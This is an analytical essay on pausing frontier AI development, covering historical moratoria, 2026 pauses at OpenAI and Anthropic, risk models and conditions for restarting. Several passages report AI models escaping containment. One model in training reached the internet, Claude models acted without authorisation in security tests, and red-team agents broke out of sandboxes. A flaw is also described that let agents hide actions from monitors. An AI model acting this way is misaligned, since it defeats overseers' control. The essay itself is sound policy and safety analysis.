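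Even perfect figures would not settle the matter, because navies grow when countries expect to fight. Another commenter pointed out that the United States would not have had more than 30 large carriers in 1945 without the war. The rapid growth also came several years after the treaty limits lapsed. The reader's better point is that aircraft improved throughout the treaty years and made carriers far more useful than they had been in 1922. Similarly, developers might restart after a long AI pause with different chips and methods from those they used before it.

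### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

Heninger's explanation implies that bans rarely end cleanly. The study's example is recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues, writing as a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, published a letter in *Science* warning that altered bacteria might spread antibiotic resistance or genes from cancer-causing viruses. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until the risks were clearer. AI Impacts calls this an Academy ban on all recombinant DNA experiments, but the halt was voluntary and didn't cover many of them.

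The halt ended because scientists agreed on precautions. About 140 of them met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and proposed matching the safeguards to the risk of each experiment. These included physical safeguards, such as sealed laboratories, and biological ones, such as weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of the research, turned these ideas into guidelines that its grant holders had to follow. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory containment and banned some experiments outright.

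Some permitted experiments still had to wait for a strain of bacteria weakened for safety. The microbiologist Roy Curtiss took much longer than expected to produce one, and the NIH approved it only at the end of 1976. Local politicians in Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, also halted the riskier experiments there for several months from July 1976.

The field then grew quickly. Scientists made human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and American regulators approved it as a medicine in 1982. The NIH began to loosen its guidelines at the end of 1978, as experience suggested the risks were smaller than scientists had feared. This growth does not show an overhang, because the technique was only about a year old when the halt began. It had no established trend to return to, and investors were just discovering it.

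The case shows that a voluntary halt can end when a set condition is met and be replaced by rules that work. It helped that one agency paid for much of the research and could withhold money from anyone who broke the rules, a power no funder has over the leading AI companies.

### Nuclear testing, 1958 to 1961

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. They relied on matching public promises, with no treaty or inspections. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower announced that the United States was free to resume but would give notice first. The Soviet government promised not to test unless a Western country did. France had made no promise and exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

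The Soviet Union ended the nuclear testing moratorium during the Berlin crisis, blaming Western military threats. It announced the decision at the end of August 1961 and tested on 1 September. The United States resumed testing underground two weeks later but did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962. In a speech that March, President Kennedy accused the Soviet Union of secretly preparing its tests during the negotiations and ruled out another moratorium without inspections.

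The Arms Control Association's count of tests shows how abruptly both countries restarted:

| Year | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 |

The Soviet Union carried out all 59 of its 1961 nuclear tests in little more than two months. One of them, at about 50 megatons, remains the largest human-made explosion. Weapons designers on both sides had kept working during the moratorium, so they had a stock of ideas to test when it ended. That stock of ideas resembles an overhang of unused algorithms more than an overhang of chips.

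Some of the surge had other causes. The crises over Berlin and Cuba would have encouraged testing anyway. The figure for 1958 is unusually high because both sides hurried to finish tests before the halt. AI companies might do the same if governments announced the start of a pause in advance.

In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, though they could still test underground. Barnett's example of a temporary ban that became permanent fits this history only loosely, because the original moratorium had collapsed and the lasting ban came from later negotiations.

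Of the older cases, this one most resembles an AI pause between the United States and China, because each side feared that the other would gain a military advantage. It is only one case, but it suggests that a country can gain several months by preparing to restart while its rival waits.

### Bird flu research, 2012 to 2013

By the end of 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Ferrets catch flu much as people do, so critics feared that an escaped virus could start a pandemic. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other researchers announced in *Nature* and *Science* that they would pause such work for 60 days to give governments time to discuss it.

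The pause lasted a year. In January 2013 the researchers declared that it had served its purpose. The World Health Organization had published safety guidance, and some governments had reviewed their rules. Scientists could restart only in countries that had decided on conditions for the research, which the United States had not yet done. A month later the US health department published criteria for funding it. Among other things, applicants had to show that the virus could arise naturally and that no safer method would answer the same question.

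In August 2013, Fouchier, Kawaoka and colleagues announced plans for similar experiments on H7N9, another bird flu that had begun to infect people in China.

### Gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2017

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities, such as spreading more easily. In 2014 US federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That October the government stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It asked scientists who already had grants to stop voluntarily. The pause affected 21 projects at first, and the NIH later exempted ten of them.

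The government lifted the pause in December 2017, after more than three years of studies and consultations. In its place, the health department set up a panel to weigh the risks and benefits of each proposal before the government would fund it. By early 2019 the panel had approved two flu projects, one in Kawaoka's laboratory and one in Fouchier's.

The dispute continued after the pause ended in 2017. In 2024 the White House announced a broader policy on dangerous pathogen research, due to take effect in May 2025. The day before it took effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace it. He also ordered them to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until the replacement was in place, which partly restored the earlier pause.

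Both virus pauses lasted longer than many scientists had expected, and new restrictions followed, as Heninger's explanation would predict. Neither pause ended in a burst of experiments. But only a few laboratories did this work, mostly with public money, and none had been stockpiling equipment to use after the pause. An AI company, by contrast, would have a large stock of new chips and customers willing to pay for a better model.

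### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

The first AI pause of the year followed the Hugging Face breach in July. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running its most capable models on research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Other research continued, as did work on customer products, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

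OpenAI was also cautious because it decided on 7 August that its next model, Astra, might have reached the level of hacking ability that its safety rules class as critical. It let each project resume only once the project met stricter rules on isolation and monitoring, and it gave priority to safety research. If the monitoring system raises a top-priority alert, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the cost of the inference it covers.

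Part of the pause lasted longer than the two weeks. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it studied the results of smaller ones, and that run was still on hold in late August, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

The new safeguards soon failed. On 20 September a model in training found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot on the internet. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any inference that let them use tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that before restarting, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and test the system further by attacking it. The company abandoned training the model involved. On 28 September it halted the release of GPT-6.1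 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

OpenAI then set teams of AI agents to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, escaped their restricted environments and reached the internet. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, once it had repaired the weaknesses, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Under the one restriction that remained, OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access and gives them stored copies of web pages instead, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*.

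OpenAI set these conditions and decided when it had met them, and outside evaluators had less say. On 22 October METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and the safety group Redwood Research described several further weaknesses they had found in a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched the flaws affecting its main safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

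The restart provides almost no evidence about overhang, because little could build up in 11 days. Even if compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, it grows by about 4 percent in that time.

### Anthropic's pauses in 2026

Anthropic also stopped some work in the summer, after its Claude models took unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks. By 31 August it had resumed the outside cybersecurity tests and most of its reinforcement learning. Some high-risk training environments stayed closed until staff could check them by hand or improve the new system that blocks suspicious actions, according to *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (2026), an article on the Russian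 technology site iXBT.

For part of the summer, both rivals were holding back, but they had no agreement to do so. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify, rather than case-by-case decisions.

Anthropic postponed pretraining until January, a delay of at least six weeks, as a precaution. When Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, he said no safety or security incident had prompted it. Anthropic has also held back the general release of some advanced models and limited the use of one inside the company, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*.

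Anthropic had already disclosed a pretraining delay of more than a month, which may be the same delay, in the filing for its stock market listing. The company attributed the delay to the risk of theft and warned that such pauses could postpone revenue and leave it behind its competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026).

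Anthropic is using the time to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to make its models' behaviour more reliable. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it has also fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These numbers describe effort but do not show how much safer the next training run will be.

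The delay may have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly understates the effect. The estimate is small mainly because the company's other research continues. By Gan's formula, even a complete six-week halt to capability research at the start of an 18-month takeoff would delay the end of the takeoff by only about two weeks.

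Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to help build its successors. Lifland expects this wait to matter more than the pretraining delay if the company keeps it up throughout a takeoff. In his model, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between mid-October and 18 November, in the weeks before Amodei's announcement, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, although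 one day's trading is weak evidence of what a delay costs.

Anthropic has not published a test it must pass before pretraining begins. Amodei wrote that the company would extend the delay if, by January, it was "not satisfied with our safety and security progress", according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*.

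## Does a longer pause lower the risk?

A pause lowers the risk of catastrophe if people use the time to make later AI models safer, and if the existing models are not too dangerous in the meantime. But during the pause, other dangers continue, and people die of diseases that advanced AI might have cured. Nobody has measured how these effects compare. People who have modelled the question had to assume every important number, so their results depend on those assumptions.

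### Why standing still is not safe

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object to models in which stopping technological progress is perfectly safe, because stopping leaves people exposed to any dangerous technology that already exists. Their state risk and transition risk correspond to state hazard and step hazard in Gan's model. Goff (2025) explains that a transition risk disappears once the new technology is established.

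Faster progress reduces state risk because society spends less time at each dangerous level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that a richer society will give up more for safety. Transition risk comes from taking a dangerous step, such as running a dangerous experiment, and is no larger if the step happens ten years sooner. A permanent ban on advanced AI could therefore avoid transition risk altogether, while a temporary pause only postpones it unless people learn something useful before the restart.

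One analysis concludes that the rate of progress with the least risk is usually above zero and may be high. That result concerns technology in general, so it doesn't show whether AI should advance faster or slower. The answer for AI depends largely on how much of the danger comes from having today's models and how much from building the next ones.

### A pause that teaches nothing

Gan applies this distinction to a pause in which safety researchers learn nothing. Gan uses the 18-month takeoff described earlier, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. The AI Futures Project's forecasters offered the 75 percent figure as an example in *How to pace the US frontier* and said they were highly uncertain. Gan assumes that half the danger is state hazard and half step hazard.

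The cumulative hazard, H, is the sum of the hazard over every month of the takeoff. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H), so a 75 percent probability corresponds to an H of 1.386.

Developers' existing model carries a state hazard of about 0.235 percent a month, so a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff would add 12 × 0.00235, or about 0.028, to the cumulative hazard.

After the restart, developers advance faster than they otherwise would have, as in the catch-up formula. They spend less time at each capability level, which lowers state hazard by 0.201. Step hazard stays the same because they still have to build the same series of models.

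The cumulative hazard falls by 0.173 overall, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 70.3 percent, or 4.7 percentage points.

This pause is useful because of the overhang, which Belrose feared would make a restart dangerous. If compute stopped growing during the pause, the extra year of waiting would raise the probability of catastrophe by about 0.7 percentage points. If all the danger were step hazard, the pause would make no difference.

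The starting date matters too, because more capable models are more dangerous to keep. By month 12.8, the state hazard has risen to about 2 percent a month, and a year of waiting adds as much risk as the faster restart removes. A pause that begins later than that raises the risk if nothing is learned during it.

A pause would have a smaller benefit if the starting risk were lower. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10 percent. If the hazards are scaled down so that the full-speed risk is 10 percent, the same one-year pause lowers it to about 8.8 percent.

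### What if danger rises faster than speed?

Gan's result depends on step hazard rising only in proportion to speed. If developers advance twice as fast, the step hazard per month doubles, but they make the same progress in half the time, so the total step hazard is unchanged.

There is good reason to doubt this assumption because, as Belrose argued, faster progress leaves developers less time to find and correct faults in each model. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes Trammell and Aschenbrenner as accepting that faster growth increases transition risk if danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. Gan acknowledges that this could make catching up harmful instead of beneficial.

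The reversal can be large. The table extends Gan's calculation to longer pauses and compares his assumption with one in which the monthly step hazard rises with the square of speed. Both versions start with a 75 percent risk at full speed and assume that safety researchers learn nothing.

| Length of pause at the start | Risk if danger is proportional to speed | Risk if danger rises with the square of speed |
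|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| 1 year | 70% | 78% |
| 2 years | 65% | 85% |
| 5 years | 59% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 years | 62% | Over 99.9% |

In the middle column, the benefit peaks after about five years. By then, developers would pass through the dangerous levels so quickly that going faster would reduce the risk by almost nothing, while the existing model would still add a little danger every month. In the right-hand column, every extra year of pause makes the restart more dangerous. A one-year pause breaks even if the step hazard rises with roughly the 1.6th power of speed.

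The figures for five and ten years depend on the same assumptions about compute as the catch-up formula, so they are not realistic forecasts. But they show that the value of a long pause without safety progress depends almost entirely on how danger changes with speed, which nobody knows. If danger rises steeply with speed, a slow restart matters more than the length of the pause.

### What safety research adds

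The case for a pause is much stronger if researchers learn something during it. In Gan's main scenario, a month of safety research at the usual level of effort removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Twelve months leave about 36 percent of that hazard (0.917¹²), which lowers the cumulative hazard after the restart from 1.386 to 0.493. Waiting adds 0.018, for a total of 0.511, or a 40 percent chance of catastrophe.

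The AI Futures Project had guessed that careful regulation could cut the risk from 75 percent to around 40 percent. Gan treated this as the effect of a one-year pause and chose the 8.3 percent to produce the same result. The calculation therefore can't show that a pause would reduce the risk to 40 percent, only how productive the research would have to be for the guess to be right.

Moving the chips from capability research to safety research would help more. Gan assumes that researchers would then learn about 2.2 times as fast as usual. Under that assumption, a one-year pause at the start would cut the risk to 15 percent if developers afterwards advanced at their old pace. In a similar scenario where they use their extra chips to catch up, the risk is 20 percent.

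Gan assumes that researchers keep removing the same share of the remaining danger each month. On that assumption, five years of ordinary safety research would remove more than 99 percent of later hazard. But research usually gets harder once people have solved the easier problems, and a safety technique that works on today's models may fail on very different ones. Both would reduce the value of a long pause much more than that of a short one.

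### What delay costs people alive today

More is at stake than the risk of catastrophe. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers the interests of people alive now, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

Bostrom assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live, and that a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the only options were to launch now or never, launching would increase life expectancy if the chance of killing everyone was below about 97 percent (1 − 40/1,400). If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

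People can also wait for a safer launch. In Bostrom's timing model, the chance of disaster falls by a fixed percentage each year, while 2.5 percent of people die each year from ordinary causes. The best time to launch is when the remaining risk has fallen to:

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r is the rate of safety progress. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, r is about 0.105 and the formula gives about 19 percent. At that level of risk, another year of research would raise the chance of a safe launch by about two percentage points, but roughly the same share of people would die before they could benefit.

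The table gives the best delay for several starting risks. The second column is the risk at which further waiting stops being worthwhile.

| Yearly fall in risk | Stop waiting at | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
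| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A higher starting risk justifies a longer delay. The longest delays come when that risk is very high and safety progress is moderate, because people gain too little from waiting if progress is very slow and don't need to wait long if it is very fast.

Some of these answers depend heavily on the assumptions. With a starting risk of 50 percent and safety progress of 1 percent a year, the best choice is to launch immediately. If people value each future year 3 percent less than the one before, the best delay becomes 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, launching immediately is best again. These assumptions matter much less when safety progress is fast. At 50 percent a year, the best delay is between three and four years in all three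 cases.

A longer pause also leaves more time for other disasters to happen. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander lists nuclear war and engineered pandemics among the threats that advanced AI might help prevent. He expects the risk from AI to fall as researchers work on it, while these other risks accumulate. He thinks this could justify a delay of decades, but not centuries.

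### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

The main objection is that the calculation leaves out future generations. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Oliver Habryka argued that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to risk humanity's survival for a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he was working out the consequences of one moral view, which he would not endorse on its own. He added that governments, too, spend far more on the people they serve now than on those who might live in the distant future.

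Counting future people can greatly change the answer. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of launching advanced AI against the danger that humanity destroys itself in some other way first. In this model, waiting is worthwhile as long as it improves the odds of a safe launch faster than the other dangers accumulate.

If those other dangers amount to 0.1 percent a year, and the risk from AI starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best delay would be about 29 years, compared with eight months in Bostrom's model. If the other dangers were 1 percent a year, perhaps because existing AI models were themselves dangerous, the best delay would be about eight years. These rates are only illustrations, but they show that much of the disagreement about long pauses is about whose interests count.

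Jan Kulveit objected in the same comments that even people alive today want more than long and healthy lives. They may also want to live in a world they understand, and want their children to be happy and the world to continue. Bostrom's paper suggests that the wish to protect grandchildren by waiting roughly balances the wish to save grandparents by hurrying. That answers only part of the objection, because someone can also want humanity to continue after everyone they know has died.

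In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone risks an AI apocalypse, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. He also doubts that many people would accept even a 1 percent chance of apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. Calculating average life expectancy can't settle who has the right to accept that risk for everyone else.

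Another commenter pointed out that superintelligence could lead to outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls it. If such outcomes are likely enough, life expectancy is the wrong measure and a longer delay becomes easier to justify.

### Is it better to pause early or late?

The pauses discussed so far mostly come at the start of a takeoff. Gan finds that this is usually the best time to learn, because the existing model is still fairly safe and nearly all of the danger is still to come. What researchers learn then can make every later model safer.

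Ignoring any catching up after the restart, a month of waiting lowers the risk if that month's safety research removes more future hazard than the existing model adds. At the start of the takeoff in Gan's scenario, research has to remove only about 0.17 percent of later hazard each month to justify the wait. By month 15, the existing model's state hazard is about 5 percent a month, so research has to remove about 5 percent of later hazard each month to offset it. From month 15.9 on, ordinary safety research can no longer remove enough hazard to offset the wait.

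The AI Futures Project prefers to slow down towards the end of a takeoff. Its forecasters argue that going too fast is most dangerous then, and that the smarter AI systems available by that point can help with safety research and governance. They criticise a fixed limit on research compute because it adds most of the extra time at lower capability levels, when they think extra time is less useful.

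Gan tested part of this argument by assuming that safety research became three times as productive over the takeoff. Pausing at the start was still best. It was nearly best when, instead, half of what researchers had learned became useless by the end. A substantially later pause was better only when both assumptions held, and the gain was small. A one-year pause starting in month 9.2 cut the risk from 75 percent to 27 percent, while one at the start cut it to 30 percent.

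Bostrom expects a far larger increase in productivity. He thinks safety researchers will learn quickly once they can study the system they intend to launch and use it in their research. In his main examples, the risk falls by 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months and 25 percent a year for the next year. The rate then drops to 5 or 10 percent for five years, and to 2 percent after that.

If researchers had been reducing the risk by 5 percent a year before they had the finished system, the first rate is about 23 times as fast. Gan considered only a threefold increase, so the two models' results differ partly because the assumed benefits of studying a more capable system are very different. Little evidence supports either figure.

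In Bostrom's models, a pause lowers the risk quickly at first and then more slowly, so for many starting risks the best pause lasts months or a few years. In one example, the system is five years away, the risk starts at 50 percent, and safety research cuts it by 5 percent a year until the system arrives. The best pause is then 1.3 years, which cuts the risk roughly in half. Another five years of pausing, at 5 percent a year, would remove less than a quarter of what remains. The models often favour building the system sooner and pausing once it exists, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

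A late pause also requires developers to hold a very capable system without letting it cause harm. Bostrom's basic calculation assumes that the unlaunched system adds no danger during the pause. Doubling the death rate at that stage shortened some of his optimal pauses and left others unchanged. Gan assumes that state hazard rises steeply with capability. Under that assumption, a long stop near the end of the takeoff is extremely dangerous.

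Plan A depends on keeping this danger low. According to Astral Codex Ten, the plan would pause AI development at about the level of the best human experts, then use AI systems for around ten years to work on alignment, or making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend. The systems would run in heavily guarded data centres under constant monitoring. Alexander thinks such controls could work for AI at that level but not for superintelligence.

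OpenAI's containment failures in July and September 2026 give some reason for caution. Better-prepared data centres might safely contain more capable systems, but developers would need to show this before relying on a long, late pause.

The spread of AI capabilities is another reason to slow down earlier. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that if security is weak, staying longer at a lower capability level leaves competitors less to steal or imitate.

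An early pause has political risks, however. Bostrom warns that if people pause too early and learn little, they may decide that the pause was pointless and refuse another one when it would help more. A pause might also become permanent, and then nobody would receive the benefits of advanced AI.

Gan compared several rules under ten sets of assumptions about safety research and how long the danger lasts. A one-year pause near the start, with the spare chips moved to safety research, lowered the risk under all ten, by 21 to 68 percentage points. A rule that slowed development only when the monthly risk reached a limit was less reliable, and its effect ranged from a 74-point fall in risk to a 24-point rise. Delaying later did better when more capable AI or more compute made safety research more productive, or when the danger continued after the takeoff. These results favour early safety work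 when its productivity is uncertain, but all ten sets of assumptions were tested in the same basic model.

Developers could also let the length of a pause depend on what they learn. In another version of Bostrom's model, they don't know how dangerous the system is, but they test it repeatedly as they make it safer. They launch sooner if it passes and wait longer if it fails. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 years to 3 years and cuts the risk at launch from 15.1 percent to 11.5 percent. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 years, while the risk rises from 15.4 percent to 16.9 percent. Bostrom's measure of overall benefit improves in both cases, even though the tests he assumes can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk.

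## What should have to be true before development resumes?

If the length of a pause depends on what researchers learn, somebody has to decide when they have learned enough. The proposals so far rely on a calendar date, a technical test, an appointed body's judgment, or public consent. Earlier treaties offer little guidance. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined eight weapons and environmental agreements and found none with a specific condition for ending the whole agreement once its purpose was achieved. The agreements mainly set out how a dissatisfied member can leave.

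Finke judges possible exit conditions partly by accuracy (how well they track the real danger) and verifiability (whether everyone can tell that they hold). The two tend to conflict. A fixed date is easy to verify but tracks the danger poorly. Progress in safety research tracks it much better, but rival governments may not agree on how much progress there has been.

### A calendar date

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked AI companies to "pause for at least 6 months" the training of models more powerful than GPT-4. The signatories wanted companies and outside experts to use the pause to write protocols that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", but did not clearly make these protocols a condition for restarting. Nine days later, in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute conceded that the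 governance measures it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".

When a pause has an end date, its negotiators decide in advance when development resumes, regardless of later evidence. Anyone who wants more time has to win an extension, so the burden of proof falls on the people who think AI is still dangerous.

A pause with a fixed end date can easily end before it is safe to resume development, or before the pause has had any effect. According to Astral Codex Ten, most participants in the 2023 debate thought companies needed more than six months to prepare their next big training runs even without a pause. Finke adds that developers who expect a pause to expire can spend it preparing to speed up, and that a vote on renewal gives them an obvious moment to lobby.

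More recently, in October 2026, more than two dozen researchers suggested a much later restart, after a pause of perhaps ten years, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Chipmakers would stop producing chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing models. This would probably make an early restart slow, since factories would first have to start producing training chips again. But ten years is still a guess about how long safety research will take.

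### A technical test

One possible condition for resuming development is evidence from safety tests of the AI itself. In 2023 Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI described one version to Marketplace, in *You realized the AI you’re creating may be dangerous. Now what?* Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause development until it could show the model was safe enough, and competitors with similar models would pause too. Schuett wanted governments to enforce this eventually. In the meantime, outside auditors could run the tests and write the duty to pause into their contracts with developers.

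Under a rule like this, companies can carry on until a test reveals a danger, so the burden of proof falls on the testers. Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, objects that the testers would need complete lists of dangerous capabilities and of the situations in which they might appear, as well as a reliable test for each. No such lists exist. Miotti would require developers to provide positive evidence of safety before they build a powerful model, as companies do in other high-risk industries such as nuclear power.

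Engineers in those industries often present such evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An AI developer would start with an overall claim, for example that training a certain model has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe. It would then break this into smaller claims and support each with evidence, and independent reviewers would look for the weakest step. If a safety case were the test for ending a pause, a project could resume once the reviewers accepted its argument.

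An AI developer could argue that its model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop the model if it tried, or that the model would not try. The first argument gets harder to make as models improve. The second depends on containment, which failed at OpenAI in July and September 2026. The third requires the developer to rule out deception.

A safety case is better than a fixed list of tests because it requires the developer to explain why its tests are sufficient. But reviewers still have to judge that explanation, and they will usually know less about the model than the developer does.

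Barnett and Scher (2025) propose a much less specific standard in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. (This is Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, not the Matthew Barnett of the 2023 debate.) They would lift a global halt once humanity has "justified confidence that advanced AI development will not cause catastrophe". This puts the burden of proof on those who want to restart, but it is unclear who would decide whether they had met it. The paper requires this confidence of humanity in one passage and of the AI field in another. It is also unclear what evidence would be enough, because Barnett and Scher think the field lacks even a theoretical roadmap for solving the safety problems with confidence. They accept that the halt might last "years, decades, or centuries".

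In practice, a vague standard might end a pause much sooner than that. A government under economic pressure could declare that its confidence was justified, and critics would have no agreed measurement to prove it wrong.

Competition can weaken rules, including those that companies set for themselves. In 2023 Anthropic promised to halt work that might be dangerous. In early 2026 it loosened the promise and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026). Anthropic explained that government policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, which is not evidence that the work had become safer. Anthropic also plans to begin pretraining in January if it is satisfied with its own progress, which again leaves the decision to the company.

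### The judgment of an appointed body

Governments could instead ask a council of experts to decide. Finke considers having the council estimate the chance of human extinction over, say, the next 25 years, with and without the restrictions. Governments might not accept the answer, since they may care about different risks or tolerate more danger than the council does.

How much danger is acceptable is a question of values. In Bostrom's model, which counts only people alive today, waiting longer can stop being worthwhile when the risk is still 19 percent. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, call even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable. Two experts who agree that the risk is 10 percent could therefore give opposite advice about restarting.

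Governments could limit the council's discretion by giving it a narrower question. Finke suggests a list of problems for researchers to solve, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The council would then judge only whether the solutions were correct. But the list might omit the most important problem because nobody had thought of it.

A regulator's legal powers also affect who bears the burden of proof. Mathur reports that under the legislation Amodei proposed in November 2026, government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test frontier models, and regulators could block training or releases if they found the risk unacceptable. Regulators have to make the case for stopping if development can go ahead unless they block it, but the company has to make the case for starting if it needs their approval first.

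MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, puts the burden on those who want to restart. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what it took to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues think the halt could last decades.

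The fuller version of the proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), suggests four conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- Researchers have spent years successfully solving alignment problems.
- There is an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous AI.
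- A cautious AI project exists under global monitoring.

World leaders could add other conditions, such as a plan for mass unemployment. These conditions are suggestions, and the treaty's articles on revision and duration do not include them. The treaty has no end date. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would have to approve any fundamental change by consensus. A technical body could adjust definitions and technical limits, based partly on its tests of models that members train within the rules, but the council could veto its changes. All members would review the treaty every three years.

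A member could leave by giving 12 months' notice and citing extraordinary events. It would have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force. These terms are meant to stop a country from restarting simply by leaving.

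Finke recommends a shorter agreement that would raise a cap on training compute in steps. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions for raising the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A country could leave with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest build of a frontier data centre has taken.

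The two plans differ most in what happens when governments disagree. Under MIRI's treaty, the restrictions stay in place if either the United States or China objects to loosening them. Under Finke's plan, the restrictions expire unless governments agree to extend them, so a government that wanted to restart could refuse every proposed condition and wait. Finke expects signatories to value a way out, and fewer governments might join an agreement that either superpower could prolong forever.

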